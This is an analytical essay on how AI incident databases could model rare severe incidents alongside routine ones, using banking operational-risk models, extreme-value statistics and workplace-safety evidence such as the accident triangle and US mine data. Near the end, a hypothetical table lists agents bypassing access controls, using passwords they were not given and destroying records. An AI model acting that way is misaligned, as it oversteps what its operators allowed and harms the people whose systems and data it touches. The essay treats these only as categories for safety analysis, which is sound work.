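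Neither California nor New York makes individual reports public, so outside researchers will have to rely on official summaries. California's reports are closed even to records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York will publish anonymised, aggregated information from 2028.

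A severe-only channel can also miss harm that builds up from small events. Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through their framework, and five reached the highest level of escalation. Only one, a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, did so through the immediate triggers. The other four depended on grouping related incidents. One of those four was a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose users were producing about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. An assessor who took the images one at a time would have found no incident severe enough to escalate. The sample is small, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently.

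### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

An accident that seriously injures 51 people can have the same cause as one that injures 50, but only the first passes New York's casualty threshold. Graded scales don't remove this problem. Gomez and colleagues put the deepfake wave at level 3 of 5 in one passage and at level 4 or 5 in another, which places it on both sides of the usual cutoff for "severe".

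Analysts can estimate the boundary between severe and routine incidents from the data. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses a large database of cybercrime complaints with an algorithm that finds the threshold for extreme losses automatically. This prevents analysts from moving the threshold to get the trend they want. But the algorithm finds the point where the severity curve changes shape, which need not be where the causes change. The threshold can also move as new complaints arrive, so the same event might be classed as extreme in one year's analysis and ordinary in the next.

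A boundary based on mechanism is easier to defend. An analyst could separate incidents in which an agent acted outside its operator's control from those in which a person used AI to deceive someone, whatever the harm. People can often apply that test on the day of the incident, before anyone knows how much harm it caused. The incidents of special concern would then include some harmless ones, so the analyst would be studying a kind of incident that could cause severe harm. Some cases would still be borderline, such as an agent that follows a criminal's instructions and then goes further than the criminal intended.

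### Studying events that have hardly happened

Analysing severe incidents separately makes the shortage of data worse. Finding no catastrophes among 1,200 incidents at least gave a weak upper bound on their rate. An analyst who sets those 1,200 aside has no data left from which to estimate a rate, whatever statistical method they use.

Defenders of separation reply that analysts should study rare, severe incidents through causes and scenarios. Countries can agree to report a single case of smallpox without estimating how often the disease will return, because doctors know how it spreads and what it does.

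Insurers use scenarios in this way for cyber catastrophes. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* sets out a framework for estimating losses from extreme events. It opens with the WannaCry ransomware, which spread across 150 countries in May 2017 and locked staff in Britain's National Health Service out of their computers. The insurer Beazley has published a model that includes three named scenarios: an attack through widely used software, malware that spreads by itself, and an attack on a single industry. The inputs include how far the event spreads between regions and what share of daily revenue firms lose. Beazley also applies the model to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024. Beazley sells cyber insurance, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but the method is open to anyone.

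As a simplified example, suppose an AI agent disables a program that 10,000 firms rely on. Each firm normally takes in $200,000 a day and loses half of that for five days, so the total loss is $5 billion. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and would prevent the event entirely pays for itself if the event has more than a 0.2% chance of happening each year. The regulator therefore only needs to judge whether the annual probability is above or below 0.2%, rather than estimate it precisely.

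That judgement can still be hard, and two experts may differ by a factor of a hundred. Scenarios also cover only the disasters that somebody has thought of. If no agent has ever disabled a program on this scale, the analyst has to guess the five-day recovery time or estimate it from smaller outages. An analyst who uses smaller outages is borrowing from routine data again, though only for the part of the event that small and large outages have in common.

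## The case for one record with linked models

The outage scenario kept the severe event separate but took the recovery time from smaller outages. An analyst can do this more systematically by keeping every incident in one database, giving the severe ones their own model, and deciding for each quantity how much to borrow from the rest of the record. Pooled and separate analysis are the two extremes, in which the analyst borrows everything or nothing.

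The best-developed examples come from banking. In the 2000s, regulators let banks use their own models to estimate losses from fraud, computer failures and other mishaps. The banks had records of many small losses and very few huge ones, much as AI incident databases have many routine incidents and few severe ones.

### Borrowing from similar categories

Suppose a database adds a category for AI agents that break into power companies, and the category has no severe incidents in its first two years. Similar categories, such as break-ins at hospitals and banks, each average two a year. Analyzing the new category separately gives a rate of 0 a year, which is hard to believe after only two years. Full pooling gives it the same rate as the others, 2 a year, which does not account for the two years without a severe incident.

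With partial pooling, the analyst treats the evidence from the similar categories as k extra years of data on the new one:

estimate = (k × r + n) / (k + T)

Here r is the average yearly rate in the similar categories, and n is the number of severe incidents in the new category over T years. If the similar categories count as one year of data (k = 1), the estimate is (2 + 0)/(1 + 2) = 0.67 a year.

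Statisticians call this a gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that incidents in each category occur at random around a fixed yearly rate (a Poisson distribution) and that the rates differ between categories according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) derives the formula for bank losses and shows that a category's own record counts for more with each year of data. After ten quiet years, the estimate for the power companies would be 0.18. If a severe incident happened in the third year, the estimate would rise to 0.75.

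After the two quiet years, the model also estimates a 44% chance of at least one severe incident in the coming year. A separate analysis would estimate zero, and full pooling would estimate 86%.

The value of k depends on how much the similar categories differ. In this model, k equals r divided by the variance of their rates.

| Spread of rates among similar categories (standard deviation) | k | Estimate for the new category |
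|---|---|---|
| 0.6 a year | 5 | 1.43 |
| 1.4 a year | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3.2 a year | 0.2 | 0.18 |

If there are many similar categories, the analyst can estimate the spread from their records. Otherwise someone has to judge it. One method is to ask an expert for a best estimate of the rate and a range that the expert thinks has a two-thirds chance of containing the true rate.

Counting evidence in years works only if the categories have similar exposure. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, multiply each bank's rate by a measure of its size, such as its income or number of transactions. If agents did only a tenth as much work at power companies as in the similar categories, the analyst would have expected 0.2 severe incidents a year from the start, and two years without one would lower that estimate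 only to 0.17.

Lambrigger and colleagues also add a third source, expert opinion, to a bank's own losses and industry data. Their formula assumes that the experts form their opinions without regard to the losses in the data. That assumption would be hard to meet for AI, because the experts read about the same incidents in the news. An analyst could count one break-in twice, first as an incident and then as the reason for an expert's pessimism.

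The power-company example uses data only from other severe incidents, so an analyst can accept it and still reject the claim that scams carry information about break-ins. It does assume that break-ins at power companies and hospitals are similar enough to compare, but that assumption is much easier to defend.

### The threshold model

Borrowing rates between categories doesn't tell an analyst how bad a severe incident could be. For that, analysts can use the kind of threshold model that Eling and Wirfs fitted to cyber losses, with a generalised Pareto distribution for events above a threshold u. Joined to the rest of the record, the model is

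Pr(X > x) = Pr(X > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)  for x > u

The first factor is the share of all events that exceed the threshold, which the analyst calculates from the whole record. The second is the generalised Pareto formula, so routine incidents affect only the first factor.

The generalised Pareto distribution is a natural choice for modelling the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold. Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved that, for a large class of distributions, these amounts approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the pattern of smaller events. Its shape parameter, ξ, determines the kind of tail.

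| Shape parameter ξ | Severity above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Has a maximum |
| 0 | Has a thin, exponential tail |
| Above 0 but below 1 | Has a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ and a finite average |
| 1 or more | Has a power-law tail so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite |

The theorem does not determine how high the threshold must be. If it is too low, routine events with a different pattern distort ξ, and if it is too high, too few events remain to estimate ξ with much certainty. Analysts can look for a compromise by raising the threshold in steps and refitting the model each time. Once the generalised Pareto distribution fits above one threshold, it should fit above all higher ones with the same ξ, so they look for the point at which the estimate of ξ stops changing. But each step removes data, so the estimates may start to fluctuate before they have settled.

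Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, had plenty of data to estimate the tail. Of 565 armed conflicts with more than 3,000 casualties each, they kept the 331 above a threshold of 25,000 and estimated ξ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. When they rescaled casualties to today's world population, they raised the threshold to 145,000 but found that 50,000 would also have given a satisfactory fit. With only 20 conflicts above the threshold, the standard error would have been about 0.5, and the 95% interval for ξ would have run from about 0.5 to 2.5. That range covers everything from a moderately heavy tail to one with an infinite average.

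Bank regulators faced the same difficulty. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014) acknowledges that banks may have to choose the threshold largely from graphs, because they have few or no losses at the severities that matter most. It tells them to check how much their estimates change under other reasonable choices.

### Forecasting an event larger than any on record

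Suppose a record contains 1,000 events of size 1 or more, 100 of size 10 or more, and 20 of size 100 or more. Size could be the loss in units of $10,000, so an event of size 10,000 would cost $100 million. An analyst wants to know how many events of size 10,000 or more to expect in another record this large.

Between size 1 and size 10, the number of events falls by a factor of 10. Size 10,000 is four tenfold steps above size 1, so extending this pattern gives

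1,000 / 10⁴ = 0.1 events

Between size 10 and size 100, the number falls by a factor of only 5. Size 10,000 is two tenfold steps above size 100, so extending this pattern gives

20 / 5² = 0.8 events

With 0.1 expected events, there is about a 10% chance of at least one. With 0.8, the chance is about 55%.

A single power law fitted to all three counts gives a forecast close to the lower one. The record contains 1,100 opportunities for an event to reach the next size (1,000 at size 1 and 100 at size 10), and events did so 120 times, or 10.9% per step. The forecast is therefore 1,000 × 0.109⁴ = 0.14. This rate depends almost entirely on the 1,000 opportunities at size 1, even though the 100 at size 10 are closer in size to the event being forecast.

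The higher forecast depends heavily on the 20 largest events. They are 20% of the 100 events that reached size 10, but a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 13% to 29%. The forecast is 100 times the cube of this share, so the same interval gives forecasts from about 0.2 to 2.5.

That interval does not include the pooled forecast. If the true share were 10%, as in the first step, 20 or more of the 100 events would reach size 100 only about 0.2% of the time. The analyst therefore has good evidence that the number of events falls more slowly above size 10. But the forecast also assumes that the number keeps falling at that rate above size 100, and the counts can't be used to check this. To test for another change above size 100, the analyst would need the sizes of the 20 largest events, and probably more than 20 events that large.

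### How banks joined small and large losses

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, requires banks to hold capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) against this risk. Under the rules in the committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a bank could calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor approved.

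The model had to estimate a yearly loss so large that the bank would exceed it only once in 1,000 years. American rules required at least five years of the bank's own loss data. No bank could estimate such a loss from five years of data without drawing on its smaller losses, other banks' losses or expert judgment.

The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* reports how 42 banks modelled the size of their losses in 2008. Their methods correspond closely to pooled, linked and separate analysis.

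| Approach | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| One distribution for all losses | 13 |
| One model that joins a distribution for ordinary losses to another for the tail | 12 |
| Separate models for frequent small losses and rare large ones | 8 |
| Other | 9 |

Thirteen banks used the generalised Pareto distribution for the tail, making it the most popular choice. The Basel Committee explained that frequent small losses usually differ from rare large ones "in nature and statistical behavior" and called for "sound methods to connect body and tail". It also warned that the threshold between body and tail usually had a significant effect on how much capital the model required.

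In *Practical Methods for Measuring and Managing Operational Risk in the Financial Sector*, Chapelle, Crama and colleagues (2004) worked through an example at a large financial institution. They fitted one distribution to "normal" losses and another to "extreme" losses for each combination of two business lines and two types of loss. They also proposed a way to add data on losses from outside the institution.

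The Basel Committee accepted that pooling losses across business lines and types of loss helps when data are scarce, but said that the result may misrepresent losses that come from different sources. Both points would also apply to AI incidents. An earlier survey, from 2006, found that most banks justified how finely they divided their losses only by how much data they had.

Even severe losses can have different sources. The Federal Reserve gives the example of fraud, where individuals tend to cause small losses and organised crime causes rare large ones. It accepts this as a reason to combine two distributions in one model, but discourages using more than two. In a small dataset, a few unusual losses can easily look like a separate group, and a model with many parts may just reproduce the losses already on record.

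### Combining a bank's losses with the industry's

Banks also had to decide how much to rely on one another's data. They commonly used their own records to estimate how often losses happened, and industry data to estimate how large losses could get. The Basel Committee recommended roughly this division in its draft guidance *Operational Risk*, which it finalised in 2011. The division suited the data because industry databases typically contained only losses above $1 million, according to *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009).

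Other banks took a weighted average of their own loss rate and the industry's. Some let an expert choose the weights. Another method gives more weight to the more precise estimate, which can produce a badly wrong result. Suppose a bank estimates from its own record that it has 4 large losses a year, with a standard error of 2, and the industry average is 10, with a standard error of 1. Weighting by precision gives 8.8. This is close to the industry average because that average comes from more data, even though the bank may be safer than most.

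*Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* attributes the problem to the assumption that both figures estimate the same rate. Partial pooling drops that assumption and adds the differences between banks to the uncertainty. If banks' true rates have a standard deviation of 4, the industry average is a much less precise guide to any one bank's rate, and the estimate falls to 5.1.

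Lambrigger and colleagues quote a risk executive who said in a 2006 interview, of mixing a bank's own data with outside data, "I don't think anybody has a solution for that at the moment." In the 2008 survey, many banks relied more on imagined scenarios than on either source. Scenarios accounted for a median of 55% of the capital requirement among the 31 banks that used them directly in their calculations, while a bank's own losses accounted for a median of 31% among the 32 banks that used those directly.

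Some of the bank regulators' rules would carry over to an AI incident database. The Federal Reserve told banks to treat losses with a common trigger as a single event or to model the connection between them, since otherwise one failure could look like many independent ones. It also told them to exclude large losses only with strong justification, even if the bank had since closed the business responsible. An AI incident database could likewise require strong justification for excluding severe incidents that involved models no longer in use, because their successors may have the same weakness.

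*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/959* (2018) distinguishes the thresholds above which a bank records a loss, includes it in its model, and treats it as part of the tail. The maintainers of an AI incident database could likewise record harmless events, leave them out of a model of financial losses, and fit the tail only to the largest losses. The harmless events could still be useful elsewhere, for example in scoring how close a near miss came to disaster.

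### Why regulators withdrew the banks' models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish internal models for operational-risk capital. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says that the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied too widely for anyone to compare the results. This had made capital calculations more variable and eroded confidence in them. The Committee's earlier draft guidance had warned that banks with similar risks could hold different amounts of capital because they modelled those risks differently.

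The replacement is a standard formula based on a bank's financial statements and its past losses. The final rules, published in December 2017, let each country decide whether to use the loss data, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. In countries that use it, the Basel Committee generally requires a bank without five years of good loss data to rely on the part of the formula based on its financial statements. The Committee's current standard, *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, no longer includes a chapter on internal models.

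Critics thought the formula was worse. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, called it unstable and insensitive to risk, and wanted to keep internal models but standardise how banks built them. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), from staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, found that the formula generally made capital vary more between banks than fitting a model to their losses did, and that a bank's capital requirement did not respond properly when its risks changed. The two banks had an interest in the outcome because the rules applied to them, but the finding about variation between banks challenges the Committee's case for comparability.

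The Committee objected to what happens when many institutions each build their own model and the result determines how much capital they must hold. A bank could hold less capital by choosing a thinner tail. The Committee's stated reasons do not include a finding that linked models forecast losses worse than pooled or separate ones, and nobody could have checked that quickly with a target of one year in 1,000. AI developers would also have an incentive to choose a thinner tail if they modelled their own incidents to show regulators how safe they were. The problem would be smaller if one public body published a single model for a shared database, although that body would still have to choose a threshold and decide how much information to borrow.

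### The link is an assumption

Critics of linked models can point out that the link between severe and routine incidents is an assumption. If the two kinds have different causes, borrowing from routine incidents adds error, and partial pooling reduces that error compared with full pooling but doesn't remove it. The assumption also matters most where the data are weakest, because the estimate for a category with no severe incidents depends almost entirely on what the analyst borrows and how much, whereas the analyst would barely need to borrow for a category with hundreds.

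Defenders can reply that the alternatives also make assumptions about the link. Pooled analysis assumes that routine incidents are fully informative about severe ones, and separate analysis assumes they are uninformative. A linked model replaces these assumptions with a number that the analyst has to state and anyone can change.

In the size-10,000 forecast, 20 of the 100 events that reached size 10 also reached size 100, while 10% of the 1,000 smaller events reached the next size. An analyst who thinks the smaller events are partly informative can count them as m extra events, 10% of which reached the next size. The estimated share is then (20 + 0.1m)/(100 + m), and the forecast is still 100 times the cube of that share.

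| How many extra events the smaller ones count as (m) | Estimated share reaching the next size | Expected events of size 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 15% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.13 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of six, but a regulator may not need to choose between them. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the expected number of such events is above 0.3. The regulator should then adopt it unless the smaller events should count as more than about 125 extra ones. People who disagree about the safeguard can debate whether the smaller events should count for that much, using evidence on whether small and large events have the same causes.

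People can still choose a convenient assumption when they have to state it. Banks had to document their assumptions for supervisors, and the Basel Committee still found that their results varied too much. An analyst could reduce this risk by fixing the value of m before seeing the year's data and publishing forecasts for other values of m alongside the main forecast.

As a further safeguard, the Federal Reserve looked especially hard at any bank that lowered its risk estimate by mixing in outside data. Applied to AI, this rule would treat the two invented examples differently. Borrowing raises the estimate for the power companies from 0 to 0.67 severe incidents a year, so a mistake there would probably lead to unnecessary precautions. In the size-10,000 example, any borrowing from the smaller events lowers the forecast, so a mistake could leave people unprepared for a $100 million loss. An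 analyst who uses routine incidents to argue that severe ones are less likely should therefore need stronger evidence that the two are related.

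## Whether minor incidents predict severe ones

Data on routine incidents can improve estimates for severe ones only if the two are related. Workplace safety researchers have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many companies have taken the ratio to mean that preventing small accidents prevents large ones.

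### The accident triangle

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his files have disappeared. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) gives the number of accidents he studied as about 50,000, while other accounts give more than 75,000. Frank Bird repeated the count in 1966 with 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and got a different ratio, and later counts have produced others.

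| Data | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury |
| Bird, 1966 | 1 serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with damage only and 600 near misses |
| Confined spaces, 1991 | 1 serious injury or death to 1.2 minor injuries |
| British workplaces, mid-1990s | 1 death to 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries costing three or more days of work and 2,754 minor injuries |

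The rows use different categories, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the first three range from about one minor injury per serious injury to 29, too wide a range for any of these ratios to be a general law.

Even a stable ratio would prove little. Any record in which severe accidents are rarer than mild ones forms a triangle, including one that mixes paper cuts with explosions. Users of the triangle often run together three separate claims:

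- Minor and severe accidents occur in a fixed ratio.
- Minor and severe accidents have the same causes.
- Reducing minor accidents reduces severe ones.

*Beyond the Safety Triangle* repeats an example from the safety researcher Hale that fits all three claims. An object falls from a crane and may kill the person below, graze them or miss. The cause is the same each time, and securing the load would prevent every outcome. But a count of minor accidents on the same building site would include both the graze and a wrist strained lifting a box, which could not have been fatal.

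### A test on 27,446 mines

American mines must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal regulator. Yorio and Moore used reports from 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine with more minor incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. Only 668 of the mines' combined years of operation, or roughly one in 300, included a death.

The results are odds ratios, so 1.10 means each extra incident is associated with 10% higher odds of a death the following year. Deaths are rare enough here that the odds are almost the same as the probability.

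| Each extra incident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The two columns differ so much because large mines have more injuries and more deaths. Mines averaged 5.48 lost-time injuries in the year before one with a death and 0.53 in the year before one without, a tenfold difference. Per hour worked, the difference was only about twofold. Doubling the hours worked was associated with about 70% higher odds of a death, a larger increase than the adjusted one for a permanently disabling injury.

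After the adjustment, nearly 150,000 injuries in the two middle rows were almost no help in predicting later deaths. A permanently disabling injury at an otherwise average mine, however, would raise the chance of a death there the next year from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 220.

Events without injury also remained significant, but this may partly reflect the type of mine, which the models did not include. About three quarters of these events were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. Nearly half the mines in the sample produced sand and gravel, usually from open pits, which have no roof to fall. Events without injury may therefore have been more common in underground mines, where people may also face other dangers.

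Yorio and Moore calculate that it takes about 83 near misses to match the effect of one permanently disabling injury. This appears to be a mistake, because odds ratios multiply. Each near miss raises the odds by a factor of 1.08, so it takes about 25 to reach 6.63, the odds ratio for one permanently disabling injury. With the adjusted figures from the same dataset, it takes about 16.

The result also depends on how severity is defined. Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the total number of working days lost to injury in a year. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that lost 1 to 16 days were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that lost none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines that lost 17 to 100 days, and 2.69 times as high for those that lost more than 100. This looks much more like a triangle than the earlier results did. But the researchers chose these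 groups after trying various cut-offs and looking for noticeable differences, which tends to exaggerate the pattern. A fairer test would apply the same groups to mines outside the sample.

Both sets of results suggest that the most serious non-fatal injuries are the most informative about fatal ones. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that the ten most dangerous test queries forecast language model failures better than the full set of queries did.

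### Prediction without a shared cause

Yorio and Moore did not test whether minor incidents and deaths had the same causes, but they still conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths by an unknown proportion. In *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), Moore, Yorio and colleagues argue that this should hold even without a common cause, because a campaign against minor incidents may also improve workers' skills and the mine's safety culture.

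Reducing minor incidents might save lives, but the mining data can't establish that it does. Suppose badly run mines have more hand injuries and more deaths. Hand injuries would then predict deaths, and a regulator could use them to decide which mines to inspect. If a mine responded by issuing thicker gloves, hand injuries would fall but the risk of a death would stay the same. The injury count would also become a worse predictor, since it would no longer distinguish well-run mines from badly run mines with good gloves. To show that reducing minor incidents saves lives, researchers would need to compare mines that tried it with similar mines that did not.

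Moore and colleagues also list the leading causes at each level of severity, which differ greatly. Powered haulage, which covers vehicles and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths. Handling materials caused about a third of lost-time injuries and 46% of permanent disabilities, but it is not among the ten leading causes of death. Roof falls accounted for 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths.

The reporting rules explain part of this difference. Mines have to report an unplanned roof fall even if nobody is hurt, but they don't have to report a truck narrowly missing a worker. Haulage therefore accounts for only 0.4% of recorded near misses. An analyst who treated the recorded near misses as a representative sample of all the dangers in a mine would spend most of the safety budget on roofs.

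Combining the percentages with the total number of incidents gives an approximate ratio for each hazard.

| Hazard | Lost-time injuries | Deaths | Lost-time injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling materials | 33,600 | 10 at most | More than 3,000 |
| Slips and falls | 24,600 | 75 | 330 |
| Machinery | 11,300 | 145 | 78 |
| Roof falls | 3,400 | 67 | 50 |
| Powered haulage | 10,000 | 220 | 45 |
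| Dust explosions | Fewer than 800 | 71 | Fewer than 12 |

The figure for explosions depends heavily on the Upper Big Branch disaster of 2010, which killed 29 people. Even without the explosions row, the ratios differ by a factor of more than 60. The average across all hazards, about 130 lost-time injuries per death, is far from the ratio for most hazards in the table.

These ratios show how a company could reduce minor injuries without saving many lives. If the mines had halved accidents from handling materials, and each level of severity had fallen in proportion, lost-time injuries would have dropped by 17% and deaths by less than 1%. Halving haulage accidents would have reduced lost-time injuries by 5% and deaths by 14%. The first reduction would look better in a pooled trend, even though it would have prevented at most five deaths, compared with about 110 for the second.

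### Comparing causes directly

Other researchers have compared the causes of fatal and non-fatal accidents directly, with mixed results. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* (Salminen, Saari and colleagues, 1992) investigated 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal, at the scene. The fatal accidents differed from the others in type and in contributing factors, which favoured separate causes over Heinrich's view. With only 20 fatal accidents, the study could detect only large differences. It also compared fatal accidents with other serious ones, so it doesn't show how either group compares with minor accidents.

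Yorio and Moore cite two later studies that disagree. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found support for the view that minor and severe accidents have distinct causes, while Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) found that causes were consistent across severity levels on Britain's railways. Both could be right about their own field, particularly if railway accidents involve a narrower range of hazards than accidents across many workplaces.

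The result can also depend on which causes researchers compare. *Learning from Dangerous Occurrences in the Chemical Industries* (Hare, Goff and Holroyd, 2015) compared ordinary workplace injuries with 557 "dangerous occurrences", such as leaks of flammable liquid, at British chemical sites between 2007 and 2013. Some of these occurrences could have led to a major accident. Human or organisational failures directly caused about 30% of the dangerous occurrences and 56% of the injuries. Other important causes of the dangerous occurrences included corroded pipes, worn equipment and excess pressure.

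The underlying causes were more alike. Poor operating procedures and poor risk assessment were common in both groups, although maintenance and plant design were also prominent causes of the dangerous occurrences. An analyst would probably separate the two groups based on direct causes but might pool them based on underlying causes. But broad categories can again make different accidents look alike. "Poor risk assessment" could describe both a worker lifting a heavy drum and a reactor with an undersized relief valve.

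The injury figures may not be representative. Hare and colleagues had causal information for only 347 of the 2,238 injuries and deaths, and inspectors may have recorded causes more often for some kinds of accident than for others.

### Texas City and the limits of injury rates

After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a panel chaired by James Baker reviewed safety at the company's American refineries. It found that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

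Safety engineers distinguish occupational safety from process safety. *Occupational Safety & Process Safety* (Clay, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) explains that occupational safety concerns accidents that tend to affect individual workers, such as falls and vehicle collisions. Process safety concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases, which can also harm people outside the site. The Baker Panel concluded that managing occupational safety effectively "does not ensure the presence of an effective process safety management system".

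The injury rate can stay low while the risk of a severe accident rises. If a maintenance worker accidentally disables the device that stops a tank from overfilling, nobody gets hurt that day. The injury rate stays low, and may even fall, until the tank overflows months later. Adding a handrail would lower the injury rate without making the overflow any less likely.

In 2010, Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl described a similar pattern across the oil and gas industry. Minor accidents had fallen substantially, but deaths had not fallen in the previous five to eight years. They blamed companies' attention to minor accidents. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since deaths might have stopped falling for other reasons.

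The two kinds of safety are still somewhat connected. Clay and colleagues note that badly run organisations tend to have problems in many areas, and that a cut in staff or funding can affect both kinds of safety. A very high injury rate might therefore be a reason to inspect a refinery, but a low rate doesn't justify assuming that the refinery is safe.

Injury reports can also contain information about process safety. In one case from Britain's safety regulator, two workers breathed chlorine after pumps and seals failed and the gas flowed back through the water pipes into an open tank. None of the site's several hazard studies had identified this route. The operator reported the event as two injuries and argued that it would not have had to report anything if nobody had been hurt. The regulator disagreed, but accepted that it might never have heard of the event without the injuries. In another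 case, a distillery spilled about 2,000 litres of strong alcohol through a broken sight glass. The spill hurt nobody and did not ignite, so a record of injuries would not have included it.

Both events belong in a study of dangerous leaks, although only one injured anyone. This supports pooling all the reports and then sorting them by what happened rather than by how much harm resulted. Sorting matters because an unsorted pool would contain roughly a thousand injuries for each dangerous leak or similar event. Clay and colleagues found about 450 of these events, coded as dangerous occurrences, over seven years, while British employers report about 70,000 non-fatal injuries every year across all industries.

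Even well-sorted injury reports give a biased sample, because someone has to be near the equipment to get hurt. Clay and colleagues warn that such reports may overstate operators' mistakes, understate design flaws, and miss the danger from normally unstaffed sites. They can also make human intervention look more reliable than it is. If a worker stops a leak by closing a valve and burns a hand doing it, the report records a successful intervention, but on another day nobody might be there to close the valve.

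### Grouping accidents by hazard

Linda Bellamy, a safety consultant, concluded in 2015 that smaller accidents can help prevent major ones as long as the analysis stays within one type of hazard. Her work draws on a Dutch project that analysed workplace accidents. According to OSHwiki's *Which management system failures are responsible for occupational accidents*, the project team used about 9,000 investigations to build 36 models, one for each hazard, such as "struck by moving vehicle". The models show which safeguards failed before each accident. The team also surveyed how long people in the Netherlands were exposed to each hazard, so that analysts could calculate accident rates.

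By 2018 the STORYBUILDER database held records of more than 30,000 workplace accidents and about 330 releases of hazardous substances (Bellamy, 2018, *The use of the STORYBUILDER database*). In one version of the data, 209 of 312 releases had no victims and only three killed anyone.

Bellamy also compared 118 accidents at Dutch chemical sites with 64 refinery accidents in the EU's database of major accidents. She calculated how often each of 18 kinds of safeguard had failed in each group, and the correlation between the two sets of failure rates was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern. She presented this as evidence that Dutch data could be useful elsewhere in Europe. It may also be evidence that milder and more severe accidents share causes within a hazard type. Only about one in ten of the Dutch releases were serious enough for the EU database, so she was probably comparing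 mostly milder events with more severe ones. But 18 broad categories can hide differences in detail, and the two groups of accidents differed in country and year as well as severity.

Within a hazard, analysts can narrow the comparison to accidents that followed the same path, but a closer match leaves fewer cases to learn from. Bellamy gives the example of an accident at Shell's plant in Moerdijk. The database had 18 cases in which the safeguards on a chemical reaction failed. In three of them, temperature control had also failed, and no other accident had the exact combination of failures seen at Moerdijk.

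The Dutch workplace data are also less useful for studying minor accidents than their size suggests. *Investigated serious occupational accidents in the Netherlands, 1998-2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) describes 20,030 investigations, all of serious accidents. Researchers can use the data to compare deaths with other serious injuries, but the data include few of the cuts and bruises at the bottom of Heinrich's triangle.

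The evidence supports using minor incidents to predict severe ones when both involve the same hazard and follow similar steps. This support comes more from comparisons of causes than from successful forecasts. Moore and colleagues did not fit separate models for each cause of death in mines, because 668 fatal years were too few to divide. The evidence gives little support for prediction across hazards, beyond a weak signal that a badly run organisation may have more incidents of every kind. An analyst using a linked model could share a lot of information between small and large events on the same path, and very little between different hazards.

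### What similar groups of AI incidents might look like

Applying this to AI means extrapolating from workplace safety. The groups below are hypothetical, and nobody appears to have tested whether their minor incidents predict their severe ones.

| Hazard | Minor event | Severe event | Possible measure of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent bypasses access controls | A company blocks an agent's attempt to use a password it was not given | An agent breaks into a hospital's servers | Tasks run by agents with network access |
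| Agent makes a destructive mistake | An assistant deletes lecture notes that the owner recovers | An agent permanently deletes a hospital's patient records | Tasks run by agents that can delete files |
| Impersonation with deepfakes | A caller with a cloned voice steals a few hundred dollars | A gang uses deepfakes to steal $400 million | Attempted frauds, which are hard to count |
| Self-driving car misses a signal | A car runs a red light and hits nobody | A car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian | Miles driven through junctions |

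A database might file the first two rows under one heading because both involve agents, but better backups would limit the damage from a mistaken deletion and do nothing to stop a break-in. An agent that tries a password it should not have is much closer to the break-in, because it has already completed one of the steps. Nuclear regulators use a more formal version of this idea when they estimate how close an event came to damaging a reactor's core.

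Deepfake fraud may need to be divided further. Tricking a pensioner with a cloned voice and infiltrating a cryptocurrency exchange use some of the same technology, but infiltrating the exchange may also require stolen credentials and knowledge of its systems. If so, a fall in cheap voice scams would be weak evidence that another $400 million theft had become less likely.

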